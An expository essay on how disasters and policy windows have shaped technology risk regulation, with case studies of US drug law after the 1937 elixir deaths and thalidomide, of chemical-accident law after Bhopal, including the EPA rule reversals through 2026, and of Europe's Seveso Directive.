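# Timing and policy windows in the history of technology risk regulation

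## What a policy window is and how disasters can open one

Technology risk regulation is the set of laws and standards governments use to limit harm from technology. It covers the tests a drug must pass before sale, the distance aircraft must keep from one another, and the substances a factory may release. Many of its best-known rules followed an accident or a scandal, and that history has led to two claims about timing. One is that safety rules come only after a disaster. The other, which reformers tend to make before any disaster, is that the time to act is running out. A rule is reactive if a government adopts it after harm has occurred on a visible scale, and proactive if the government adopts it beforehand.

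Both claims rest on ideas about how governments come to notice a problem. Officials can attend to only a few things at once, and political scientists call the short list of problems that officials take seriously at a given time the agenda. Most problems never get onto it. Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that some policies reach the agenda and still never become law.

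### Kingdon's three streams

The most influential account of how an idea becomes policy is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied federal health and transport policy. Kingdon pictured identifying problems, drawing up solutions, and choosing among them as separate streams that run side by side, often among different people. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) explain that he rejected the textbook sequence, in which a minister identifies a problem, civil servants draw up possible solutions, and the minister then picks the best.

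The problem stream consists of the issues competing for officials' attention. Statistics can draw attention to a problem, as can evidence that an existing programme is failing, but Kingdon thought that these often need reinforcement from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals, whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

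Kingdon called the occasional joining of the three streams "coupling", and the period in which it can happen a policy window. Hudson's *Policy Windows* repeats a comparison with space flight, in which a crew that misses its launch window has to wait until the planets line up again. A new problem, a change of government or a shift in the national mood can open a policy window, according to the campaigners' guide in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. Some windows open on a known date, such as after an election, and others open without notice. Kingdon devised the term to explain how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars extended it to cover decisions. The broader sense is more useful for safety law, where a policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has a real chance of becoming law.

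A policy entrepreneur is someone, such as a senator, official, campaigner or scientist, who keeps a proposal ready and pushes it when a window opens. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues write that such people find an unmet need and a solution to fit it, carry the personal or political risk of promoting it, and assemble a team. The solution has to exist before attention arrives because, as Cairney (2017) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, attention shifts to a problem too fast for anyone to work out a good answer from scratch. Entrepreneurs therefore often start with a solution and wait for an event to attach it to.

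Far more scholars use Kingdon's terms than his method. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts described applying it. An earlier review had criticized scholars for using the same terms with different definitions. Circular reasoning is a worse problem for the history of safety rules. If the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed, the window cannot explain why the law passed. The idea is useful only where there is evidence from the time itself, such as hearings, a new majority or a jump in press coverage, and where historians can identify some windows that opened without a law passing.

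### From a disaster to a law

Disasters are the best-studied cause of policy windows, largely because of the political scientist Thomas Birkland. Kingdon had used the phrase "focusing event" loosely, and Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, reproduces his definition. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The actual or possible harm must fall on a definable area or community. Policy makers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same moment, which matters politically because officials and industry have no time to prepare their account before others start asking questions.

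Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change the policy agenda. An event leads to a new law through several steps, any of which can fail. The event draws attention, groups mobilise around the failure it exposed, they argue over what to do, and the legislature acts.

A disaster can draw attention without leading to a rule if nobody is mobilised to fight for one. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a set of lecture slides by Birkland (2005), compares how many people were mobilised by three corporate crises. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska mobilised many people, food poisoning at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain mobilised some, and the crash of a ValuJet airliner mobilised few.

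The process from disaster to policy change can also break down after groups have mobilised, because they want opposing things. School shootings in the United States take up a great deal of space on the policy agenda but seldom lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to rival advocates, who flood the debate with their own versions of the problem to crowd out the others. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to a similar dispute. The publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) contrasts it with the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which did visible damage and caused outrage that ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The harm from Three Mile Island was intangible, opinion on nuclear power was already polarised, and the results were less concrete.

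Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows how much a disaster's effect on policy depends on what is in place beforehand. In his slides, he matches more than a dozen laws and programmes, nearly all Californian, to particular earthquakes. The Field Act, which required safer school buildings, followed the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to measures on hospitals, building near faults and strengthening bridges. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create a comparable one for windstorms until 2004.

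Physical destruction does not explain the gap between earthquakes and hurricanes. Birkland first points to the people involved. A large community of seismologists and engineers had been pushing for a national earthquake programme, while hurricane specialists were few and not very visible. People also dread earthquakes more because they come without warning. Several large ones had struck the same state, and the remedies were engineering measures, whereas protection against hurricanes often means unpopular limits on where people may build. The 1977 act also fits Kingdon's account rather well. No great American earthquake had struck for six years, but Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston were among those who kept the subject alive.

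Birkland's list of laws starts from statutes and traces each one back to an earthquake, so it cannot show how many earthquakes led to no law. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. It makes disasters look more powerful than they are, and only statistical studies that also count the disasters without laws can correct for it. In Birkland's history, local boosters denied the danger after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. The earthquake helped bring about a scientific society, but no law in his list traces back to it.

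It may take several disasters to open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that windows tend to open as experience of the same failure accumulates, rather than after a single event. If that is right, the accident a law is named after may have been the last of a series that together opened the window.

COVID-19 dominated the agenda even though it did not meet the definition. DeLeo and colleagues found that it was harmful but neither sudden nor confined to one area, and that American officials knew of it before the public did. Even so, case numbers drove mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* more strongly than in any other outbreak in their data, which ran from 1995 to 2020. Congress passed eleven related laws by the third quarter of 2020, the first, worth $8.3 billion, within two days of its introduction. All eleven dealt with relief, testing,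 care or the loosening of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. The study ends while the pandemic was still under way, so it does not cover later reforms, but it shows that a policy window can lead to trillions of dollars in spending without producing any preventive rules.

Relief crowds out prevention after natural disasters too. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, found that between 1988 and mid-1996 the main American grant programme for reducing future damage received less than 2 percent of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Prevention programmes that do get funded can also be ended quickly. In 1997 the federal disaster agency set up Project Impact, which helped towns to prepare. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, supporters credited the project with the light damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that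 same year, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million of its funding. Birkland thought the project was easy to end partly because it was an executive initiative with no mandate from Congress.

### Attention, stability and the cost of change

In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" to explain why the chance for reform passes so quickly. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then, in a stage he called alarmed discovery, the public notices it and is confident that society can fix it. People next learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then fades, with occasional revivals. On this account, reformers have to finish their work before the public recognises these costs. DeLeo and colleagues contrast Downs with Birkland, who held that events can change institutions permanently, but their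 views are closer than this contrast suggests, because Downs also expected agencies and programmes created while interest was high to outlast it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that policy in a given field tends to stay almost unchanged for years and then change a great deal in a short burst. They named this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. During the quiet years, a small circle of specialists, officials and firms controls the field, helped by a shared and usually favourable idea of what it is about, its "policy image". One such image was of nuclear power as cheap, modern energy. As Birkland summarises the argument, more attention to an issue usually means more negative attention, and the image changes. Outsiders then take the matter to other committees,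 courts or levels of government, and the old circle loses control. A focusing event may start this process or only complete it. What lawmakers write into the statute during a burst is therefore especially important, since it may stay unchanged through the next quiet period.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. He gave the example of a British royal commission from the first years of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes were obvious, cities, jobs and whole industries had come to depend on the car. This is an example of lock-in, in which past choices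 make a technology or a rule hard to change. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and advised governments to favour technologies and designs that would stay easy to correct. The record of past forecasts can help show how often the dilemma has trapped regulators.

### Two kinds of window

Collingridge's problem gives the word "window" another meaning, a limited period in which a technology can still be changed or restrained without unacceptable expense or disruption. This technical window depends on how many units are in use and what people have built around them, whereas a policy window depends on attention and votes. People who warn that a window is closing do not always say which kind they mean.

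A hypothetical new home heater has a valve that sometimes sticks. In the first year, one factory has sold 4,000 of them, and a better valve would add a few dollars to the price. An engineer at the safety agency has drafted a standard, but nobody has been hurt and the legislature is busy with pensions, so the policy window is shut while the technical window is open. Twelve years later, a heater sets fire to an apartment block, and the legislature would pass almost any safety standard. By then, nine million heaters are installed in people's walls. A law can still require a better valve in every new heater, but the technical window has largely closed for those already installed.

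A policy window can close within months and open again after the next accident or election, whereas a technical window tends to close slowly and may never reopen once lock-in has set in. A warning that a bill will fail if it does not pass this session is therefore a forecast about politics, which can be checked when the session ends. Evidence that a product is getting harder to alter has to come from other sources, such as sales, replacement costs, and the number of other systems that depend on it.

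### What to ask of each case

Five questions help separate a disaster's effect on a safety rule from what would have happened anyway. The Exxon Valdez spill can illustrate them.

1. **What was the trigger?** It need not be a disaster. A court ruling, a scientific finding or a change of government can also set a law moving. For the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 the trigger was the spill of March 1989.
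2. **Did a draft exist before it?** A disaster that releases a stalled bill has done something different from one that sends officials off to think of a remedy. Congress had been fighting over oil spill legislation for fourteen years.
3. **How long did the law take?** The answer depends on where the count begins. The act became law in August 1990, less than seventeen months after the spill, but well over a decade after the fight began.
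4. **What would probably have happened without the trigger?** Nobody can observe this, so the evidence is indirect: whether a bill was already gaining votes, or whether similar countries passed similar laws with no disaster of their own. Fourteen years of deadlock suggest that the oil bill would have gone on waiting, though they cannot prove it.
5. **Did the rule last?** Repeal is the obvious way for a rule to fail, but a government can also starve it of money or leave it unenforced. The Oil Pollution Act is still in force more than three decades later, while Project Impact lasted about four years.

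## Drug safety law in the United States, 1933–1962

Before a new medicine goes on sale in the United States, its maker must show that it is safe, under a 1938 law, and that it works, under a 1962 law. Both laws followed a drug disaster. Congress already had a bill before it each time, although writers often cite the laws as proof that safety rules come only after people have died.

### What the 1906 law allowed

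Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing it. The government could act against a drug that fell short of the strength or purity its maker claimed, or one with a false label. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the replacement law, explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a lethal drug was legal if it met its maker's standard and carried an accurate label.

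Even false labels were hard to challenge in court. After 1912, the government had to prove that a claim to cure a disease was both untrue and fraudulent, which protected any seller who believed in his own remedy. A jury acquitted the maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, spent ten years and $75,000 to get the claim that a former horse liniment treated tuberculosis removed from its label.

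The FDA had no authority over advertising. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, gives the example of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt. After losing in court at least 13 times, its owner put almost nothing on the package and made his claims about high blood pressure and liver trouble on the radio.

### Five years in Congress

In early 1933 the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, told Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, how badly the 1906 law was working. Tugwell obtained President Roosevelt's consent to replace it, and a small group of officials and outside advisers, including Cavers, began drafting in March. They had instructions to keep the FDA as a kind of police force, acting only after an offence. A licensing system would have protected consumers better, but Cavers thought Congress would never accept one, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how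 to run it.

Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former New York City health commissioner, introduced the bill on June 12, 1933. He later admitted that he had not read all of it. The makers of food, drugs and cosmetics were spread across almost every congressional district, and newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising income. Opponents assumed that some law would eventually pass and set out to weaken it.

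Federal law barred the FDA from spending money to lobby Congress, so its staff put together an exhibition of products that the agency could not act against under the 1906 law. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded women and a radium tonic that had killed people. A reporter called it the "American Chamber of Horrors", and the FDA's education officer, Ruth Lamb, used the name for a book. National women's organisations became the bill's steadiest supporters. Campbell, Copeland and Lamb were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and they had a proposal ready more than four years before the disaster.

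Three disputes held the bill up:

- **Seizures.** The FDA could seize a suspect product in many places at once, and its maker then had to defend it in courts across the country. Makers of packaged remedies wanted to limit this power, and in 1935 the Senate sided with them by 44 votes to 29.
- **Poison limits.** Apple growers sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate. They wanted judges to be able to overrule the department's limits on how much could remain on it.
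- **Advertising.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, already had power over advertising and did not want to share it. In June 1936 Copeland offered to give the FDA control only over advertising that affected health, and the House refused by 190 votes to 70.

The Senate passed the bill in 1935 and the House passed its own version in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on advertising. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, and the House took no action on it for the rest of the year.

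### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors gave sulfanilamide, a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, as tablets or powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

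The company sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, or 107 people according to Junod.

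The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label was false. An "elixir" is a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have recovered it. The company paid a fine of $26,000, the largest ever under the 1906 law. Its owner told the public, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

### What the deaths added to the bill

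Cavers conceded that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, because none of them required a company to test a drug before selling it. The bills would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, since they banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed.

In late 1937 Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill on new drugs. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky followed with a fuller one, and the House committee added its text to the main bill. Chapman's text required a company to send the government reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labels. The company could start selling the drug if officials did not object within 60 days, a period officials could extend to 180 days. This requirement took effect when Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938, and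 most of the other provisions took effect a year later.

| Provision | When it entered the bill | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of cosmetics and medical devices | 1933 | Became law |
| Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as directed | 1933 | Became law |
| Directions for use on drug labels | 1933 | Became law, with mandatory warnings |
| Binding limits on poisons in food | 1933 | Became law, with a new route of appeal to the courts |
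| Several official quality grades for each food | 1933 | Copeland gave it up in 1934 |
| FDA control of advertising | 1933 | The FTC won control in March 1938 |
| Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale | After the deaths | Became law |
| Labelling that leaves out important facts counts as misleading | April 1938 | Became law |

### Did the deaths produce the law?

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) gives the usual account, in which Congress passed the 1938 Act in reaction to the poisonings. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this kind of story the "tragedy narrative": a dramatic event rouses the public, and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. They use the 1938 Act to challenge the idea that tragedy alone produces regulation, drawing on Copeland's papers and the archives of the FDA, the American Medical Association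 and the congressional committees.

The FDA's own account gives the deaths a smaller role than the tragedy narrative does. Ballentine wrote in the agency's magazine that most of the arguments had been resolved by 1937 but that Congress had stalled, and that the deaths hastened the final vote. It is doubtful that most of the arguments had been resolved by then. Most of the bill's clauses were settled, but Congress did not resolve any of the three big disputes until 1938, and the bill's opponents evidently kept fighting it after a hundred deaths. The House debated advertising in January, three months after the deaths, and the FTC's supporters won. The apple growers then persuaded the House committee to let any federal district court block a food or drug regulation. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said that keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting this. The House passed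 the bill with the clause in it, and negotiators from the two chambers softened it in June.

Public outcry is also hard to find in the record of the main bill, although the FDA's official history credits an outcry with propelling it through Congress. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, but Cavers found that the *New York Times* seemed to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. People knew about the poisonings, but few seem to have connected them with a particular bill.

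Officials made that connection for Congress. Lawmakers could have responded to the deaths in other ways, such as banning one solvent or raising fines. When both houses asked Wallace for a report, he used it to call for licensing new drugs. Campbell named other medicines that had blinded or killed people and argued that such cases would continue without a new law. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Carpenter's later book on the FDA documented how its officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. The 1938 Act fits that description, although Campbell had sought a stronger law long before the elixir went on sale.

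Some of the pressure was unofficial. According to a story Junod found in Lamb's papers, a rumour spread as the bill stalled in the Senate that a film about the poisonings would feature the child star Shirley Temple as a victim. One senator who had been holding out was reportedly furious. Junod does not vouch for the story, and Lamb hinted that nobody had ever planned a film.

Congress would probably have replaced the 1906 law even without the deaths. Cavers wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt this, and although he admitted to being a biased judge, the opponents' tactics support his view. The deaths probably led Congress to act sooner, since the House committee had held the Senate's bill for seven months before they occurred and sent it to the floor six months afterwards. Their effect on the law's content is much clearer. Five years after the main bill's drafters had ruled out licensing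 as politically impossible, the Senate passed Copeland's separate new-drug bill without debate.

### Drug prices, thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next push for reform began in December 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices before his antitrust subcommittee. One early target was a steroid that sold to pharmacists for roughly eleven times what it cost to make. Doctors told the subcommittee that companies were also promoting new drugs with little evidence that they worked. To address both problems, Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs were effective and, after three years, to license their patents to competitors.

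Under the 1938 Act, the FDA could ask companies for evidence that a drug was safe but could not require proof that it worked. Its commissioner, George Larrick, later testified that the agency did consider whether a lifesaving drug worked, because a drug such as insulin would fail any test of safety that ignored its benefits. Seidman adds in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that much of the safety evidence was weak and often amounted to testimonials from doctors.

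In June 1962, the Senate Judiciary Committee weakened Kefauver's bill and removed the patent proposal. On July 15, the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. A West German company had introduced the sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries had prescribed it, often for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children. Kelsey had used the power Congress created after the elixir deaths to refuse the American application repeatedly, because the safety evidence was inadequate.

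Frances Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first objected to its approval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the link emerged in Germany and Australia, and that the data then available gave FDA reviewers no reason to suspect it. Seidman attributes the United States' escape to a mixture of luck and unusual dedication. The escape was incomplete because the 1938 Act let companies send out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision, and 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. About 20,000 patients took it, including 624 reported to be pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken tablets from this supply early in pregnancy.

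Within weeks the Senate passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, 1962. Companies now had to give "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, based on adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Congress did not restore Kefauver's patent proposal.

The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. It became law because it was already in the bill before Congress when the story broke. The Cato Institute is right that the main changes concerned efficacy, but the new law also addressed a safety failure. Companies now had to submit animal and laboratory results and a testing plan before trying a drug on people, and researchers generally had to obtain patients' consent. Those rules would have caught the careless distribution of thalidomide, although nobody can say whether they would have revealed the danger to unborn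 children.

The two laws partly support the claim that disasters produce safety rules. The elixir deaths sped up the passage of a law that reformers had mostly written by 1933, and also led to its most important clause. In 1962 the thalidomide disaster saved a bill whose central requirement came from an inquiry into prices. Earlier drafts determined much of what Congress passed, especially where the disaster did not suggest an obvious remedy.

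### How the laws have lasted

The 1938 Act remains the basis of American drug regulation and still requires proof of efficacy. Compliance has become far more demanding. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

In the 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments cost consumers more than they saved. He estimated that avoiding useless drugs saved consumers about $100 million a year, while fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition cost them at least $350 million. He based the savings estimate on sales. Demand for new drugs before 1962 had not fallen much after four years on the market, so he concluded that few of them had been a waste of money.

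That inference assumes doctors would have noticed when a drug did not work. Seidman doubted that they could learn much from their own patients without large controlled experiments, and the FDA's review of drugs on sale before 1962 supports his doubt. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective.

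## Industrial chemicals: the Bhopal accident and the laws on toxic substances

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to give the government evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Makers of solvents, dyes and flame retardants had no such duty, and until the 1970s few governments had any general law on industrial chemicals. Since then, governments have passed two kinds of law. Plant-safety laws deal with fires, explosions and leaks at places that make or store dangerous chemicals. Substance laws deal with what a chemical does to people and wildlife over years of ordinary use. Accidents explain a good deal of plant-safety law but much less of substance law.

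### Bhopal and Institute

Just after midnight on December 3, 1984, water in a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, reacted with liquid methyl isocyanate and sent a cloud of poisonous gas over the city. Jasanoff's *Restoring reason* gives estimates of up to 3,500 immediate deaths and 150,000 permanent injuries, and adds that nobody will ever know the exact figures. Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) called the accident the worst civilian technological disaster in history.

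Indians never agreed on who was to blame. Union Carbide said that a disgruntled employee had sabotaged the tank, while its critics blamed the company's negligence or a world economy that let multinationals take risks with poor people's lives. The government took over all the victims' claims and settled them in 1989 for $470 million. When Jasanoff visited in 2004, the government was only just releasing the last instalment of the settlement. India passed new laws, including an environment act in 1986 and stricter duties for hazardous factories in 1987, but survivors were still campaigning for someone to be held responsible for the deaths.

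American legislators could act without settling the cause of the accident, because Bhopal had drawn attention to a simpler problem at home. The federal judge Weinstein recorded in *Preliminary Reflections on the Law's Reaction to Disasters* (1986) that federal officials had very little data for judging the risk of a toxic leak. In November 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filled part of the gap with a list of 403 chemicals that could be dangerous in a plant accident. The next day it told local officials how to find these chemicals and plan for emergencies. Union Carbide announced that it had cut its stocks of toxic chemicals by 74 percent, though no law had required this.

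Union Carbide also had a plant in Institute, West Virginia, that made the gas that leaked at Bhopal. On August 11, 1985, a leak of another pesticide ingredient there sent about 135 people to hospital. That October, a government study counted 6,928 toxic chemical accidents in the United States over five years, with 135 deaths. Weinstein found that the chemical industry mostly supported new rules.

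### The 1986 reporting law

Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed on October 17, 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. It passed as part of a larger bill on Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Congress had to take up Superfund anyway because the tax that paid for it had expired in September 1985, so this policy window opened on a known date.

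The Act created local committees of officials, firefighters, company representatives and residents to write emergency plans. A plant holding more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance had to notify the authorities and help with the plan. Congress used EPA's 1985 list to define those substances. Companies also had to report accidental releases immediately and give fire departments an inventory of the hazardous chemicals on site.

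Another provision required manufacturers to report each year how much of some 300 toxic chemicals they had released into the air, water and land, including routine, legal emissions, and required EPA to put the figures in a public database. Routine emissions had no obvious connection with Bhopal. But Philadelphia and New Jersey, among others, had already passed right-to-know laws after campaigns by unions and environmental groups, and those campaigners could now attach their idea to a federal bill. The provision survived in the House by a very narrow margin.

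None of this required a company to make its plant safer. Reported releases of the original chemicals still fell by more than 40 percent in about a decade. However, companies estimate their own figures, and some of the drop came from changes in their estimation methods. The reporting duty has also survived attempts to weaken it. In December 2006, EPA let more companies file a shorter, less detailed form, and Congress reversed the change in 2009.

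### The accident provisions of 1990

Congress turned to preventing chemical accidents in the Clean Air Act Amendments, which President George H. W. Bush signed on November 15, 1990. The response to Bhopal was again part of a bill mainly about other problems, this time smog, acid rain and toxic emissions. Clean air legislation had stalled for most of the 1980s until a new president and a new Senate majority leader revived it. In October 1989, while the Senate was working on the bill, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers.

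The Act put a general duty on companies to identify hazards, run a safe plant and limit the harm from any release. It created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents, though the board received no money to start work until the end of 1997. It also required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, to write a process safety standard, and EPA to write rules protecting people outside the plant.

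OSHA finished its rule in February 1992. Congress had given EPA until November 15, 1993, but the agency did not publish its Risk Management Program rule until June 20, 1996. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes what the rule requires of any plant with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. The owner must work out the worst release that could plausibly happen, review the plant's accident history, run a prevention programme, coordinate with local emergency services, and then send EPA a plan covering all of this. The requirements are lightest for processes whose releases could not reach the public and that have had no recent accident with effects beyond the site, and heaviest for most of the chemical industry.

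Companies had three years to comply, so the first plans arrived in June 1999, more than fourteen years after Bhopal. Within weeks, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios because security officials feared that terrorists would find them on the internet. It also exempted many sellers of propane and other fuels, but the remaining companies still had to prepare and file plans.

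### West, Texas, and four changes of direction

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer store in the town of West, Texas, set off a pile of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The store had filed a risk management plan that covered only its ammonia tanks, because ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list. President Obama ordered agencies to review chemical safety in August 2013, and the accident rule has changed direction with each new administration since.

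| Date | What happened to the accident rule |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2017 | Obama's EPA tightened it, one week before he left office |
| June 2017 | Trump's EPA postponed the changes until 2019 |
| August 17, 2018 | A federal appeals court struck down the postponement |
| December 19, 2019 | Trump's EPA rescinded most of the new prevention requirements |
| March 11, 2024 | Biden's EPA restored and expanded them |
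| March 12, 2025 | Trump's EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version |
| February 24, 2026 | EPA proposed to repeal or weaken much of it |
| May 10, 2027 | Most of the 2024 requirements fall due |

The 2017 version required plants in some industries to study safer technologies, such as less dangerous chemicals. After an accident, companies had to look for root causes and hire outside auditors. They also had to hold emergency exercises and give the public more information. EPA wrote the rule in response to West but did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that had exploded there, to the list. In May 2016, federal investigators had announced that somebody started the fire deliberately. Some safety experts doubted the finding, but industry groups used it to argue that the rule addressed the wrong problem.

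Sidley, a law firm that follows the rule, notes in its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) that many of the 2017 provisions never took effect. The 2024 provisions may not either. Plants had three years to prepare for most of them, and companies and some states challenged them in court within months, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026). EPA's February 2026 proposal would alter 14 parts of the rule. EPA extended the comment period to May 11, when Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment (2026) and allied community groups filed their objections. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The rollback was still only a proposal on September 24, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* by Earthjustice, an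 environmental law group that opposes it. Unless EPA has completed the rollback since, the 2024 rule was still law in December 2026, but most plants had another five months before they had to obey its main requirements.

### Has the accident rule outlived the attention?

The requirements that Congress ordered have lasted. The 1990 provisions are still law, and plants have had to run prevention programmes and file plans under the 1996 rule through every reversal since 2017. Like Project Impact, EPA's later additions had no such mandate and have fared much worse. Congress had given EPA broad authority but had not told it to require safer-technology studies or outside audits, so a new administration could remove those requirements with a new rule.

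Fading attention to West does not explain the reversals very well. They each followed a change of president, and new accidents did not prevent them. EPA's administrator signed the 2019 repeal on November 20, 2019. A week later two explosions hit the TPC chemical plant at Port Neches, Texas, and EPA still published the repeal in December. In May 2026, with the latest rollback pending, a chemical tank in greater Los Angeles was at risk of exploding and 50,000 people had to leave their homes, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest for environmental journalists, carried a report that releases causing injury or death had risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. EPA had not withdrawn the proposal by September.

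These accidents were serious, but each was much smaller than Bhopal. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents at plants covered by the rule since 2004, with 113 deaths in total. Bhopal killed about thirty times as many people in one night. The steady run of smaller accidents has given campaigners plenty of evidence, but it has never put the issue on the agenda of a Congress that could settle it.

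In defense of the rollback, EPA says it expects companies to save about $235 million to $240 million a year, roughly 70 percent of it from not having to put safer technologies in place. EPA also points to a lack of specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidents. That argument is weak because the requirements have hardly ever applied to anyone, so such data could not exist. The fairest evidence would have to come from places with similar rules, such as New Jersey. EPA's argument that parts of the rule duplicate OSHA's is stronger, because Congress told the two agencies to coordinate.

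### Seveso

Europe's main law on plant accidents is also named after a disaster. On July 10, 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic by-product. No people died immediately, but thousands of animals did, and nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities that dioxin was involved, and the first evacuation began 16 days after the release.

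The European Communities adopted the Seveso Directive on June 24, 1982, six years after a toxic cloud escaped at Seveso, Italy. It required companies to identify major hazards and make emergency plans. The most dangerous plants had to send the authorities a safety report, and people living nearby had a right to know what to do in an accident. An earlier accident also contributed to the directive. An explosion at Flixborough, England, had killed 28 workers in 1974, and a British committee was already designing controls for major hazards when the Seveso accident happened.

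European governments have kept building on the directive, mostly by widening it or adding duties. They amended it in 1987, after Bhopal, and again in 1988, after a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine. They replaced it with a stronger version in 1996, extended that in 2003 after an explosion in Toulouse killed about 30 people, and replaced it again in 2012, mainly to match a new system for classifying chemicals. One likely reason for the contrast with the United States is that undoing a European safety rule takes far more people than rewriting an American agency's regulation. Changing a directive requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of national governments and, since the 1990s, of the European Parliament.

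### The Toxic Substances Control Act

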